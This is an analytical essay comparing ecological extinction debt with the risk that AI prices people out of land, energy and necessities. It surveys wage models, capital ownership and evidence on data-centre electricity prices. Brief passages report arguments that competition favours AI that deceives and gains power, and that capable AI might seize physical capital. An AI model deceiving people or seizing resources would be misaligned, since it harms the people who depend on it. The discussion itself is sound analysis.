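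A pensioner has a fixed income that is 1.5 times what she needs for food, rent and heating, and these costs rise by 3% a year. She will be able to pay her bills for nearly 14 years, and every annual survey until then will correctly find that she can afford what she needs. Unlike a debt, her shortfall would come mostly from price rises that have not happened yet, just as most future warming will come from future emissions. If prices stopped rising after five years, her income would stay at about 1.3 times her needs. Her shortfall is therefore committed only if the continued price rises are committed too.

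Whether a loss is committed also depends on whose responses count. If the pensioner is too old to work and has no savings or family, nothing she can do will prevent the shortfall, but legislators could quickly prevent it by linking her pension to prices. The loss is then committed relative to her own responses but not to theirs. Any claim that people are committed to a loss should therefore say who could still act.

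The hardest case is a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes, perhaps because it can live off the revenue of AI companies. Its citizens can no longer put pressure on the government by withholding money or work, so they have fewer ways to respond without its consent. That is a real loss, but they have not necessarily lost any income or services, which the state may keep providing because of elections, law, habit or decency. If the government later cut their services, they might have no way to make it stop. The loss of services would be committed only if the government were certain to cut them, and being able to cut them doesn't make that certain.

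This case shows why counting every physically possible response is a poor way to test whether a political or economic loss is committed. Officials could always choose to share what the state has, so hardly any such loss would qualify. Counting only the responses people are expected to make is also a mistake, because every forecast loss would then qualify. It is most useful to count the responses that identifiable people or institutions have the power to carry out, whether or not they are likely to. Reasonable people will disagree about which responses those are, so a claim about AI should list them so that others can challenge them.

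### From the first excess of deaths to the last seed

A committed loss is defined by what must be true of the future, but ecologists can only examine the present. Downey and Richardson's framework divides the path to extinction into six thresholds that someone could in principle check.

| Threshold | What has happened | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a local population, deaths exceed births plus net arrivals | Living plants, in falling numbers |
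| 2 | One or more populations have no living plants | Seeds or dormant parts in the soil there, and living plants elsewhere |
| 3 | One or more populations have neither plants nor seeds | Other populations |
| 4 | No living plants grow anywhere in the wild | Seeds in the soil at some sites |
| 5 | The wild has neither plants nor seeds | Perhaps cultivated plants or stored seed |
| 6 | No plants or seeds exist anywhere | Nothing |

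A count of extinct species stays at zero until the last threshold, but the earlier thresholds show how much can go wrong before then. In August 2015 Downey and Richardson searched the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's inventory of species at risk, for plants threatened by a named alien plant. Of the 196 they found, 78 were declining, 31 were stable and 6 were increasing, while the list had no trend for the other 81. The sample is not random, and many of these species also face other threats. Still, it shows that a group of plants with no extinctions can include many more declining species than increasing ones, and that the trend can be unknown for a large share of them.

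The thresholds also separate losses that need different remedies. A site at threshold 2 still has seed in its soil, so removing the invader may be enough, whereas at threshold 3 somebody has to bring seed from elsewhere. Even long-lived stores of seed shrink rapidly once plants stop adding to them, so removal alone may work only for a limited time. One European orchid can survive underground for 11 years without visible growth, and one bulrush species for up to 25. Surveyors who look only at visible plants cannot distinguish the two thresholds. They can record a site as lost when the species could still return, or miss the moment when the last seed dies.

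Crossing threshold 1 in the framework means that a population is shrinking, but it does not prove that any loss is committed. In the earlier model, the species that lost 58% of its sites shrinks for a long time and then levels off. Downey and Richardson expect that a declining species may follow different curves between different thresholds, and may recover along a different curve from the one it followed down. An observer can therefore use the thresholds to identify a species' current state, but needs other evidence to judge its future course.

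### Whether anybody could refute a hidden debt

A claim of extinction debt can't be disproved if it names neither a mechanism nor a date. Fifty years without an extinction are compatible with a delay of a hundred years, and if a hundred years pass without one, the delay could still be three hundred. So the absence of extinctions can't refute, on its own, the argument that the invaders arrived too recently to have caused any yet. But if a species is failing to replace the individuals it loses, there should be signs of that now, and ecologists have three main ways of looking for them.

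**Projecting births and deaths.** The usual method is to measure how fast individuals die and reproduce, then calculate where those rates lead. Teitsworth, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Threats Shape the Occurrence Dynamics of a Threatened Aquatic Salamander*, applied a version of this method to whole sites. They studied the Neuse River waterdog, a large salamander that lives only in two river basins in North Carolina and can live at least 18 years. In 2015 it occupied about 35% fewer sites than in 1980, while the area of nearby Raleigh-Durham had grown roughly fourfold. Over five winters the team set traps at 176 sites, though not at every site each winter, and used the catches to estimate how often waterdogs disappeared from occupied sites and how often they appeared at empty ones.

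These rates imply a long-run share of occupied sites. If g is the yearly chance that an empty site gains the animal and e is the yearly chance that an occupied site loses it, gains equal losses when the occupied share is g/(g + e). With g at 5% and e at 10%, the share settles at a third. If the animal now occupies half of the sites, the debt is the difference, a sixth of the sites. If it occupies a third or less, there is no debt. For the waterdog, the results suggested a debt in the urban populations, which droughts may speed up. The team calls it a possible debt, which seems right, since they visited 68 of the 176 sites in only one winter each.

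**Comparing old with recent fragments.** If losses lag behind damage, places damaged long ago should have lost more than similar places damaged recently. The Thai islands fit this prediction, since the same islands had lost far more mammals after 25 years than after five to seven. Holmes and Cowling, as described by Downey and Richardson, compared South African stands that an Australian acacia had invaded long ago, recently or not at all. Shrubs of the protea family had already declined steeply in the recently invaded stands. Some groups of native plants were absent from the oldest invaded stands, though bracken and one native shrub persisted there. If the oldest stands had kept as many native species as the recent ones, that would have been evidence against an extinction debt over that period. However, the comparison depends on the sites being similar, and invaders may have reached the most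 vulnerable places first.

**Testing past against present habitat.** Species that have adjusted to their surroundings should match their present habitat. If they better match the habitat of some decades ago, many of them are probably survivors from that time. Jochen Krauss and colleagues used this test in *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels*, which compared European grasslands and found a debt among plants but not among butterflies. They measured 147 grassland remnants in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Spain and Sweden on aerial photographs from around 1999–2007 and on older ones, mostly from the 1950s and 1960s. They also measured how much of the same type of grassland lay within two kilometres of each remnant. The average loss of area between the two dates ranged from 18% to 80% across the countries.

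The team then compared all 15 statistical models they could build from four measures: the past and present areas of the remnant and of the grassland around it. They scored each measure from 0 to 1 by how strongly the comparison supported including it. For the 404 plant species that specialise in these grasslands, the past area of the remnant scored 0.97, and the other three measures scored between 0.54 and 0.58. For the 76 specialist butterflies, the present area of the remnant scored 0.997, and no other measure scored above 0.37. If past habitat loss had also committed the butterflies to later losses, most of those losses had probably already happened.

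Krauss and colleagues also ran models for species that do not depend on grassland, which should have no debt there, and found no sign of one. This makes it less likely that the method finds debts everywhere. An earlier study of fragmented grasslands in Belgium had found no debt among plants, so the test can contradict the theory. Krauss and colleagues suggest that negative results may come from choosing the wrong period or scale. They may well be right, but if researchers explain every negative result this way, nobody can refute the claim that a debt exists.

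The grassland result has weaknesses too. Within single countries, only Germany showed a weak sign of a debt, partly because remnants that were large in the past tend to be large today, which makes the effects of past and present size hard to separate. The data could not show how many plant species were doomed. The butterflies may also have differed from the plants for reasons other than short lives, such as their dependence on particular food plants or their ability to fly away from poor habitat. A good match with present conditions can mean either that the delayed losses have already happened or that there was never a debt, and only a record of earlier losses can distinguish the two.

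All three methods test for a debt on the assumption that present conditions continue. They don't show whether people could still prevent the losses. Determining that requires a separate argument about the available responses.

### What would count against a debt in the AI case

A testable claim about AI would name the change that caused the debt, the people affected, what they will lose and the date by which they should have lost it. Each of the ecologists' methods then has a counterpart that could produce evidence against the claim.

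The most direct evidence against a debt would come from the rates at which people enter and leave secure positions, such as a kind of job or a home of their own. If young people entered a position at least as fast as older people left it, replacement would not be failing. If projecting those rates forward left as large a share of people secure as today, the claim that there is a debt would be wrong for that position and period. It would also count against the claim if occupations or regions that faced heavy AI competition early were doing no worse, after the predicted delay, than similar ones that faced it late.

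The human counterpart of past habitat is whatever people acquired under earlier conditions, such as savings, permanent contracts and houses bought when they were cheaper. If present wages and prices explained people's security better than these older assets did, few people would be relying on what they acquired earlier. If the older assets explained it better, that would be weaker evidence for a debt than it was in the grasslands, because retired people have always lived partly on savings. It would support the claim only if dependence on older assets grew after AI competition began, and grew most among the people exposed to it.

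Some of these tests can't produce results soon. The grassland comparison used changes over roughly 40 years, and capable AI agents have existed for only a few. For now, entry and exit rates are the most useful evidence. Several years of healthy entry into the most exposed occupations would count strongly against a debt from the AI systems already in use. More capable systems might still cause losses later, but that is a forecast about future AI and needs separate evidence.

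## The argument that AI could price people out of what they need

Anyone who forecasts that AI will take away people's livelihoods has to explain how. The simplest explanation is that firms that run AI could outbid many households for land, energy and materials. The table shows what each part of an extinction debt would correspond to in this argument.

| In ecology | Among people | Where the match is weak |
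|---|---|---|
| Habitat | Land, energy and materials, and the income to buy them | People can build power stations and raise crop yields |
| Competitor | AI systems and the firms that run them | People build the competitor, own it and can regulate it |
| Recruitment | Young people getting a first secure job or home | A person without a job may have other income, but a seedling can't live without light |
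| Refuge | Work or property that AI does not take over | People can create refuges by law or by preference |

The competitor is the weakest match, so any argument that people will lose out has to explain why owning and regulating AI would not protect them. It needs four premises:

1. AI comes to do most work more cheaply than people can.
2. AI uses land, energy and materials that people also need.
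3. These resources go to the highest bidder.
4. People's wages, property and political claims fail to keep pace with the price of necessities.

If all four hold, some people eventually cannot pay for food, housing or heating, even though the economy is richer than ever. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this outcome absolute disempowerment. It adds that firms might stop making goods for people who had come to account for a tiny share of spending, and let the supply chains for those goods decay. Entertainment could still be plentiful, because thinking would be cheap even if land was expensive.

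In relative disempowerment, the milder form, people stay well off in absolute terms, but their share of resources and decisions shrinks. US consumers now account for about 70% of the country's spending, and about 60% of its income goes to workers, so firms have good reason to make what people want. If AI earned most of the income, that reason would weaken, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth could hide the change. They would consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life fell. It requires little more than the first premise, whereas absolute disempowerment requires all four.

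Kulveit and colleagues also explain why firms would adopt AI quickly. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay a minimum wage and payroll taxes for human workers, and few comparable rules apply to AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would reduce recruitment before AI could do the work.

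### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Many commentators dispute the first premise by appealing to comparative advantage, a principle that goes back to the economist David Ricardo. They argue that people will still have work even if AI is better at everything, because both sides gain when each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce.

Suppose a woman can give 4 lessons or do 8 translations a day, while one AI server can give 60 lessons or do 600 translations. The server is better at both, but in the time it takes to give one lesson, it could do ten translations and she could do only two, so her comparative advantage is in teaching. If there are enough servers to do both kinds of work, a lesson will sell for the price of ten translations. At 25 cents a translation, she can earn $10 a day by teaching but only $2 by translating.

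Suppose also that the land and energy that produce her food could instead run a tenth of a server. A whole server earns $150 a day, so, ignoring hardware costs, its operator would pay up to $15 a day for that land and energy. Her food can't cost less than that for long, because the farmer could rent to the operator instead. She therefore can't afford to eat, even though she has the job to which she is comparatively best suited.

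Comparative advantage therefore shows that people could find work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. Barnett (2025) makes the same point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work. In a poor farming society, Barnett explains, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers starved and the resulting labour shortage pushed wages up again. If AI can replace the missing workers, there is no shortage. The lowest sustainable wage is then the cost of the energy that runs an AI worker, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

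The woman in the example would be safe if she owned the land that fed her, since she could eat its produce or collect the $15 herself. She would also be safe if there were enough land and energy to bring the rent below $10. The other premises concern these two possibilities.

### What happens to wages when land is scarce

The second premise matters much less if supply can grow with demand, and AI might help people build solar farms and chip factories faster. Korinek (2024) points out in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that if every input can be reproduced, no fixed input limits growth. Before industrialisation, land was the bottleneck, and growing populations pushed the return to labour down to subsistence. Since then labour has been the bottleneck, and its average return has risen about 20-fold from that level. Economists who model AI and wages disagree largely because they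 make different assumptions about what will be scarce next.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, makes the assumption most favourable to workers, that only computing power and human skill are scarce. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, a worker earns at most the value of the computing power it would take to replace her. As computing power grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Yet total wages never fall below their level before AGI. To see why, imagine that a small cross-section of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces exactly what people produced before. They would earn the old wages there. In a competitive economy no such move can increase output, so wages outside the zone must already be at least as high. (This holds for workers as a group. One person's pay can still drop suddenly when AI learns the last of her tasks.)

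The zone protects its residents only if they need nothing that the AI economy also uses. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production depends on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

Barnett's model includes such a resource. Its production function is

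Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Here Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour, K capital such as machines and buildings, and W land. The exponents are the shares of income that go to labour, capital and land. AI workers count as labour because they can do the same jobs as people. In a competitive market the wage is aY/L and the rent on a unit of land is cY/W. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by n while land stays fixed, the wage falls by a factor of n^c and the rent rises by a factor of n^(1−c). The amount of land that a day's wage can rent therefore falls by a factor of n, whatever land's share of income. The table compares the two effects, with technology held constant.

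| Growth in labour and capital | Wage in general goods, if land earns 5% of income | Wage in general goods, if land earns 25% | Land that a day's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 89% of its old level | 56% | 10% |
| 1,000-fold | 71% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |

For ordinary goods, the argument that AI prices people out is weak if land's share is small. With a share of 5%, technology that is 41% better would offset a 1,000-fold increase in workers and machines. But such general improvements raise wages and rents equally, so they don't help anyone rent more land. They help with necessities only if they also reduce the land each person needs. Food is an intermediate case, because growers can partly replace land with greenhouses, fertiliser and machinery. The function also assumes that land's share of income never changes, and rents would rise less if AI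 firms could easily do without land.

How close people are to being priced out depends on how cheap land is now, and some land is very cheap. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, note that the price of a median US house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, and they see few signs that this share is rising. Including urban land would raise the figure, but urban land gets its value mainly from being near other people. They expect the share to reach 100% if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but think it may stay low for a long time before that.

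Barnett also expects a delay, because he thinks AI could at first speed up invention enough to keep wages steady or raise them. But invention must slow down eventually. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. His argument about physical limits supports the second guess better than the first. A crash within 20 years would more likely come from AI workers multiplying faster than the railways, factories and other equipment they need.

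### Falling wages without a shortage of land

Wages can also fall sharply when no resource is in fixed supply. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as a range of tasks from simple to complex, with AI taking over increasingly complex ones. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, but new machines raise wages by making those tasks more valuable. If AI learns every task within 20 years, wages in its simulation rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated, while the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year.

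With the paper's parameters, the wage collapses by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5. That would be ruinous for many households, but a third of an average wage in a rich country still buys food at today's prices. The size of the fall also depends on the assumption that one unit of capital replaces exactly one unit of labour in an automated task. If replacing a worker took twice as much capital, the wage would settle at 1 instead of 0.5.

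Korinek and Suh then add a fixed resource, such as minerals, which worsens the outlook. Each new machine has fewer minerals to work with, so investors eventually stop adding machines, but automation continues. If the fixed resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and eventually settle at 0.14, even at an ordinary pace of automation that would otherwise let them rise forever. In another version of the model, AI also automates research, and wages rise without limit. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but did not build a model that combines them, so their work does not show which would be stronger.

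*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an older paper by Hanson, assumes that all inputs together have diminishing returns, but doesn't name the scarce resource that causes this. Wages first rise because computers make the remaining human jobs more valuable. Once machines can replace people, investors keep adding them until a machine earns just enough to cover its cost, and human wages then fall along with the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, a wage 16 times the subsistence level falls to subsistence in eight years. Meanwhile, economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year.

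Hanson's example implies that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%, as if fixed resources earned 23% of income. Trammell and Patel report a share of only 5%, and Hanson concedes that growth theorists often assume constant or increasing returns. The example therefore probably overstates how soon scarcity would matter, at least while natural resources remain a small part of costs.

None of these models predicts when AI will be able to do most work, and estimates for the next few years are much milder. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme scenario in which AI makes the US economy 32% larger by 2030. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages are higher. A worker in that scenario could have good reason to be angry but would be far from starving.

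### Keeping necessities off the open market

The third premise holds only where the law allows it. Governments already use zoning, food subsidies and low electricity rates for poor households to keep many things from going to the highest bidder. They could reserve farmland for growing food or guarantee every household a fixed amount of power, without stopping AI firms from buying the rest.

Taxing land could have a similar effect. If a government took all land rent in tax and shared it equally among its citizens, each could afford to rent an equal share of the land however high rents rose, because the payments would rise with the rents. Trammell and Patel say that a tax on natural resources would not be enough to contain inequality, since most income would come from other capital. But such a tax could prevent absolute disempowerment, even if it did almost nothing to reduce relative disempowerment.

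As long as a legislature can pass such measures, the loss is not committed relative to the legislature's responses. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents act through a new kind of corporation, relies on this defence. It argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that taxes on AI could support workers who lose their jobs.

In reply, Kulveit and colleagues argue that political power partly depends on economic power. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence legislators and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes from AI needs its citizens less. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) asks who would enforce the protective laws. If AI systems enforce them, people's protection depends on whether those systems care about people or have constraints built into them.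 The laws then protect people only if someone has solved the technical problem of making AI do what people want.

This reply is much stronger when applied to a distant future than to a government whose judges, police and soldiers are still people. The wage models don't address politics, so they can't show whether legislators would use their powers in time.

### Who would own the AI economy

People can live on more than wages. Barnett says his estimates cover only wages, and he is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, public support and charity. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), a post for a company that works on automating jobs, predicts that wages will collapse while living standards rise sharply. Hanson likewise finds that human incomes can grow quickly if people keep a constant share of all capital. Restrepo argues that the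 sum of wages and land rents would rise even when land is scarce, and people as a group own the land.

But without redistribution, people who own almost nothing when their wages collapse could be priced out of what they need, even if average income rose sharply. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, according to Trammell and Patel. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by American households, and the poorer half own 1%. The poorer half have about half of their wealth in property, usually a home, and Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation.

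Enough growth could make even small gifts sufficient. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, the gift would be worth $500,000 for every person on Earth after 16 doublings of that wealth. At the growth rate in Hanson's example, 16 doublings take about 24 years. But the calculation measures wealth by what it buys for human needs, so if land and food rise in price along with the fortunes, 16 doublings in dollars would not be enough, and the wait would be longer.

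Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people would keep their capital at all. He compares people living off AI to a landed aristocracy living off its tenants, and thinks a competitive AI economy would not keep supporting such a class by default. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* took up his argument in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. The argument is that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital that ordinary investors can't easily buy into, and AI systems would know better than people which ones to buy. The human share of capital could then shrink towards zero even if nothing were stolen.

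How much this matters depends on who holds the resources instead. The holders could be people who own AI, firms that AI runs, or AI agents that act for themselves.

If people own the AI and control what it earns, the gains still go to people who can be taxed. The conflict is then between rich and poor people, and redistribution can resolve it. Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital. They warn that it would need international agreement, because robot factories could move abroad much more easily than factories that depend on skilled workers.

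A firm run by AI can have human shareholders who have little say in what it does. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the firm would make decisions too quickly and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely. Such a firm might also pay its shareholders very little. Suppose two firms start with the same capital and each earn 20% a year on it. One pays half of its profit to people and reinvests the rest, while the other reinvests everything. After 30 years, the first firm's share of their combined capital has fallen from half to about 7%, even though its payments to people have grown 17-fold.

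Whether those people are better off depends on what they need to buy. The two firms' combined capital has grown about 127-fold. If land rents have grown at the same rate, the payments cover the rent on only 14% as much land as at the start. The 17-fold rise in income leaves people who buy manufactured goods disempowered in relative terms, but those who have to rent land to grow their food could become disempowered in absolute terms.

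In this example, the firm that spends less on people grows faster, and nobody intends any harm. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued more generally that companies and armed forces will compete by adopting the AI systems that serve them best, and that this competition will favour systems that replace people, deceive and gain power. The comparison with natural selection has limits, since people choose which systems to copy and can outlaw some of them. But a single cautious firm can't stop the process if its less cautious rivals take its customers.

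The third possibility is that AI agents hold resources for themselves. Hanson's model allows for autonomous machines that borrow to fund their own construction and repay the loan from their wages. Once such an agent has paid its debts, none of its income has to reach a person. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* presents a future in which people and AI agents share power to the benefit of both. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that this cooperation ends once AI neither needs people nor cares about them. On this view, growth makes people cheaper to support but gives an indifferent AI no reason to support them.

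AI could price people out of what they need even if every AI agent respected human property rights and paid for what it used. If AI agents ignored those rights, the outcome would be a takeover. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a separate AI economy could come into conflict with the human one over energy, land or minerals, and that sufficiently capable AI might then seize all physical capital. Its policy analysis excludes this case because redistribution by people would then be irrelevant.

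### Which roles could last

Work that AI can't yet do, such as much physical work, is only a temporary refuge if AI keeps improving. So is management, where Barnett expects people to keep a niche until others trust AI to make the decisions. Work that people keep even though AI could do it would be a more durable refuge.

Restrepo's model has one such refuge, which he calls supplementary work. The economy can keep growing without more of this work, which may include hospitality, crafts and live performance. Some of it might never be automated, because the computing power would be worth more elsewhere. But this holds only while people do the work for less than the machines would cost, so their wages are limited and don't grow with the economy. Like the Californian hummocks, this refuge lasts because the competitor has better places to grow. If rents kept rising, people in supplementary work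 could still be priced out.

A preference for human workers could protect people better. Customers may value service from a real person, and a society may want its priests, judges and lawmakers to be human. Korinek and Suh call such roles nostalgic jobs and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after AI could do everything. In Hanson's model, if workers' share of output fell from 25% to 5%, with customers' wish for human service preserving that 5%, wages would fall to a fifth of their old level and then rise in step with output. In his numerical example the economy doubles every 27 months, so wages would regain their old level in five to six years.

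A fixed share of output also protects workers against rising rents. If wages and rents both grow in proportion to output, a day's wage rents the same amount of land every year, though in the example this would be a fifth of what it rented before. The total share of spending that reaches people may therefore be a better guide to whether a refuge lasts than the number of jobs in it.

Nostalgic jobs have two weaknesses. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, keeping human judges might become hard to defend, and a good enough robot might pass for a human priest. The jobs also need customers who care about the difference. Wealthy people might pay for a human waiter or violinist, but AI agents spending their own money might not. These jobs would therefore probably become scarcer as the human share of capital shrank.

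Governments could also create refuges by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh calculate that, in the scenario where AI learns every task within 20 years, a government seeking the highest wage growth would start slowing automation after year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but the country would give up an increasing fraction of its possible output. It might also fall behind countries that did not slow automation.

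Finally, property can protect people even if they have no work. Someone who owns her home and the land that feeds her doesn't have to outbid anyone, however high rents rise, as long as she can pay her taxes. Her children are less secure. Young people today can save from their wages and catch up with older owners, but Trammell and Patel expect that to end once capital earns nearly all income. Children would then depend on inheritance, and an heir who spent the family's capital would have almost no way to earn it back.

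## Evidence on energy, land and computer chips

Firms that run AI already buy a lot of electricity, some land and huge numbers of chips, so part of the pricing-out argument can be checked against actual prices and quantities. A high price does not show whether a shortage will last, because prices rise in both temporary and lasting shortages.

In a temporary shortage, demand grows faster than suppliers can build. The price rises above the cost of new supply, which makes building profitable. Once the new power stations or factories open, the price falls back towards that cost. In a lasting transfer, nobody can expand supply at close to the old cost, so the price stays high and the resource goes permanently to whoever can pay. To tell the two apart, one can check whether the price returns to the cost of new supply, and whether everyone else ends up with less of the resource or only a smaller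 share of it.

### Data centres' share of electricity

The United States has the most detailed estimates. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It forecasts 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. Much of that range comes from technical assumptions. The forecast falls by about 10% if AI chips last four years instead of five, and rises by 20% if the servers that answer users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle.

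USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026) lists other forecasts for 2030, from 8% (Goldman Sachs) to 17% (the top of the range from EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities). It also cites a 1999 study's forecast that the internet would use up to half of the power on the US grid within two decades. Worldwide, the share is lower. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use just under 3% in 2030.

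Smith and colleagues combine their forecast for data centres with a forecast of total electricity demand from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America. Together, the forecasts imply that other users' consumption would grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030, from roughly 3,900 to 4,800 TWh. Data centres account for a third of the growth in total demand, so other users' share would shrink, but they would not be displaced, because they would still use more electricity than before. These are forecasts of demand, however, and meeting it would require building new power stations.

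Data centres are also spread unevenly across the country, so the national average understates their share of electricity use in some states. *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that in at least four states, the largest class of data centre alone uses 10% or more of the electricity sold. Estimates for Virginia, which has the densest cluster, range from just over 20% of the state's electricity to nearly 40%. The federal government doesn't track the figure comprehensively.

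### A shortage in the PJM region

The clearest signs of a shortage are in PJM, a grid that covers Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. Its operator holds auctions in which owners of power stations promise that their stations will be available in a future year. The winners receive payments for this capacity on top of what they earn by selling electricity.

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 to $329.17 per megawatt per day in two years (Zhang 2026, *Data centres drove a tenfold spike in PJM capacity prices*). That raised the price of a year's capacity for one kilowatt of peak demand from about $11 to about $120. A household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $330 more a year if its supplier passed on the whole increase, though data centres caused only part of that increase.

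Prices have since reached a cap of $333. *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?* notes that PJM still fell 6,623 megawatts short of its reliability target, the first time this has happened in its history. The capped price therefore probably understates the scarcity. The latest auction, for mid-2028 to mid-2029, totalled $16.4 billion. USAFacts reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of that, or 38%, to data centres, but nobody yet knows how much of it households will pay.

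High prices should encourage companies to build power stations, but a new station can wait more than five years for a grid connection. Utilities also underestimated demand. Shipley Energy's *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US* (2026) reports that within about three years, utilities raised their forecast of five-year growth in peak demand from 24 gigawatts to 166, with data centres accounting for about 90 of the 166. A power station that would be useful in 2026 had to be ordered before anyone had planned for most of this demand.

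### What has happened to household bills

Researchers disagree about whether data centres have raised household electricity prices. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, find that data centres lowered prices. The average residential customer lived in a state where data-centre capacity grew by 160% between 2019 and 2024, and the paper estimates that this growth cut the customer's electricity price by 6%.

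Electricity prices can fall when a data centre arrives because much of a bill pays for wires and power stations that cost the same however much electricity is used. Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, with fixed costs of $1 billion and running costs of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. It has to charge 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so less efficient plants have to run and running costs rise to 5.5 cents. If the utility has enough spare equipment, it spreads the $1 billion over 12 billion kilowatt-hours, and the price falls to 13.8 cents for everyone. If it has to spend another $400 million a year on new lines and plants, the price rises to 17.2 cents.

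Data centres tend to go where electricity is cheap, so a simple comparison of states could mistake the cause for the effect. To get around this, Watten and colleagues use the length of motorway that a 1947 federal plan drew through each state. The plan helps to predict where data centres went, and they argue that, for states of similar population and output, it has no other connection with today's electricity prices. That argument is hard to check, and the link between the plan and the data centres is fairly weak, although their significance test allows for this. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI. Watten and colleagues also warn that limits on new supply could reverse the effect, and their data end in 2024, before most of the trouble in PJM affected customers' bills.

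Two other studies find small increases in electricity prices. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used utility data from 2010 to 2024 and estimated that data centres raised residential prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The increase was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, and there was none at customer-owned cooperatives. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania found that the data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised industrial prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour and residential prices by $1.70, according to Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026). If that is right, competition for electricity has so far raised prices about three times as much for factories as for homes.

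*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, examines how data centres affect wholesale electricity prices, which utilities pay to generators. Kay, Reaser and Taylor ran a model in which the cheapest available power stations meet each hour's demand, with and without the data centres. In the March version of the paper, data centres had raised wholesale prices by 2–6% nationally and by more than 10% in the region that includes northern Virginia. By October, EconoTimes was quoting a national figure of 6.9% from a Dallas Fed paper. Texas has the second-largest concentration of data centres, but the effect there was under $1 per megawatt-hour, probably because Texas has led the country in building new supply.

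The table converts these results into the yearly bill of a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours at 17 cents each, or $1,700 in total. The rows for wholesale prices assume that utilities pass the whole change on to customers.

| Source | Place and period | Change in price per kilowatt-hour | Change in yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2019–2024 | 6% lower | About $110 less |
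| MIT, reported by EconoTimes | US utilities, 2010–2024 | 2.1% higher | About $35 more |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, reported by Nordqvist | Selected US utilities, 2020–2025 | 0.17 cents higher | $17 more |
| Kay and colleagues | US wholesale markets, late 2025 | 0.05–0.2 cents higher | $5–20 more |
| Kay and colleagues, low and middle scenarios | US wholesale markets, 2026–2028 | 0.5–2 cents higher | $50–200 more |

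Part of the disagreement comes from what each study holds fixed. Kay and colleagues remove data centres from their model but keep every power station, so they measure the effect before anyone builds in response. Watten and colleagues compare states over several years, during which utilities could add equipment. Both could therefore be right if prices rise at first and fall later, as in a temporary shortage. This can't be the whole explanation, because the MIT study also covers many years and still finds an increase.

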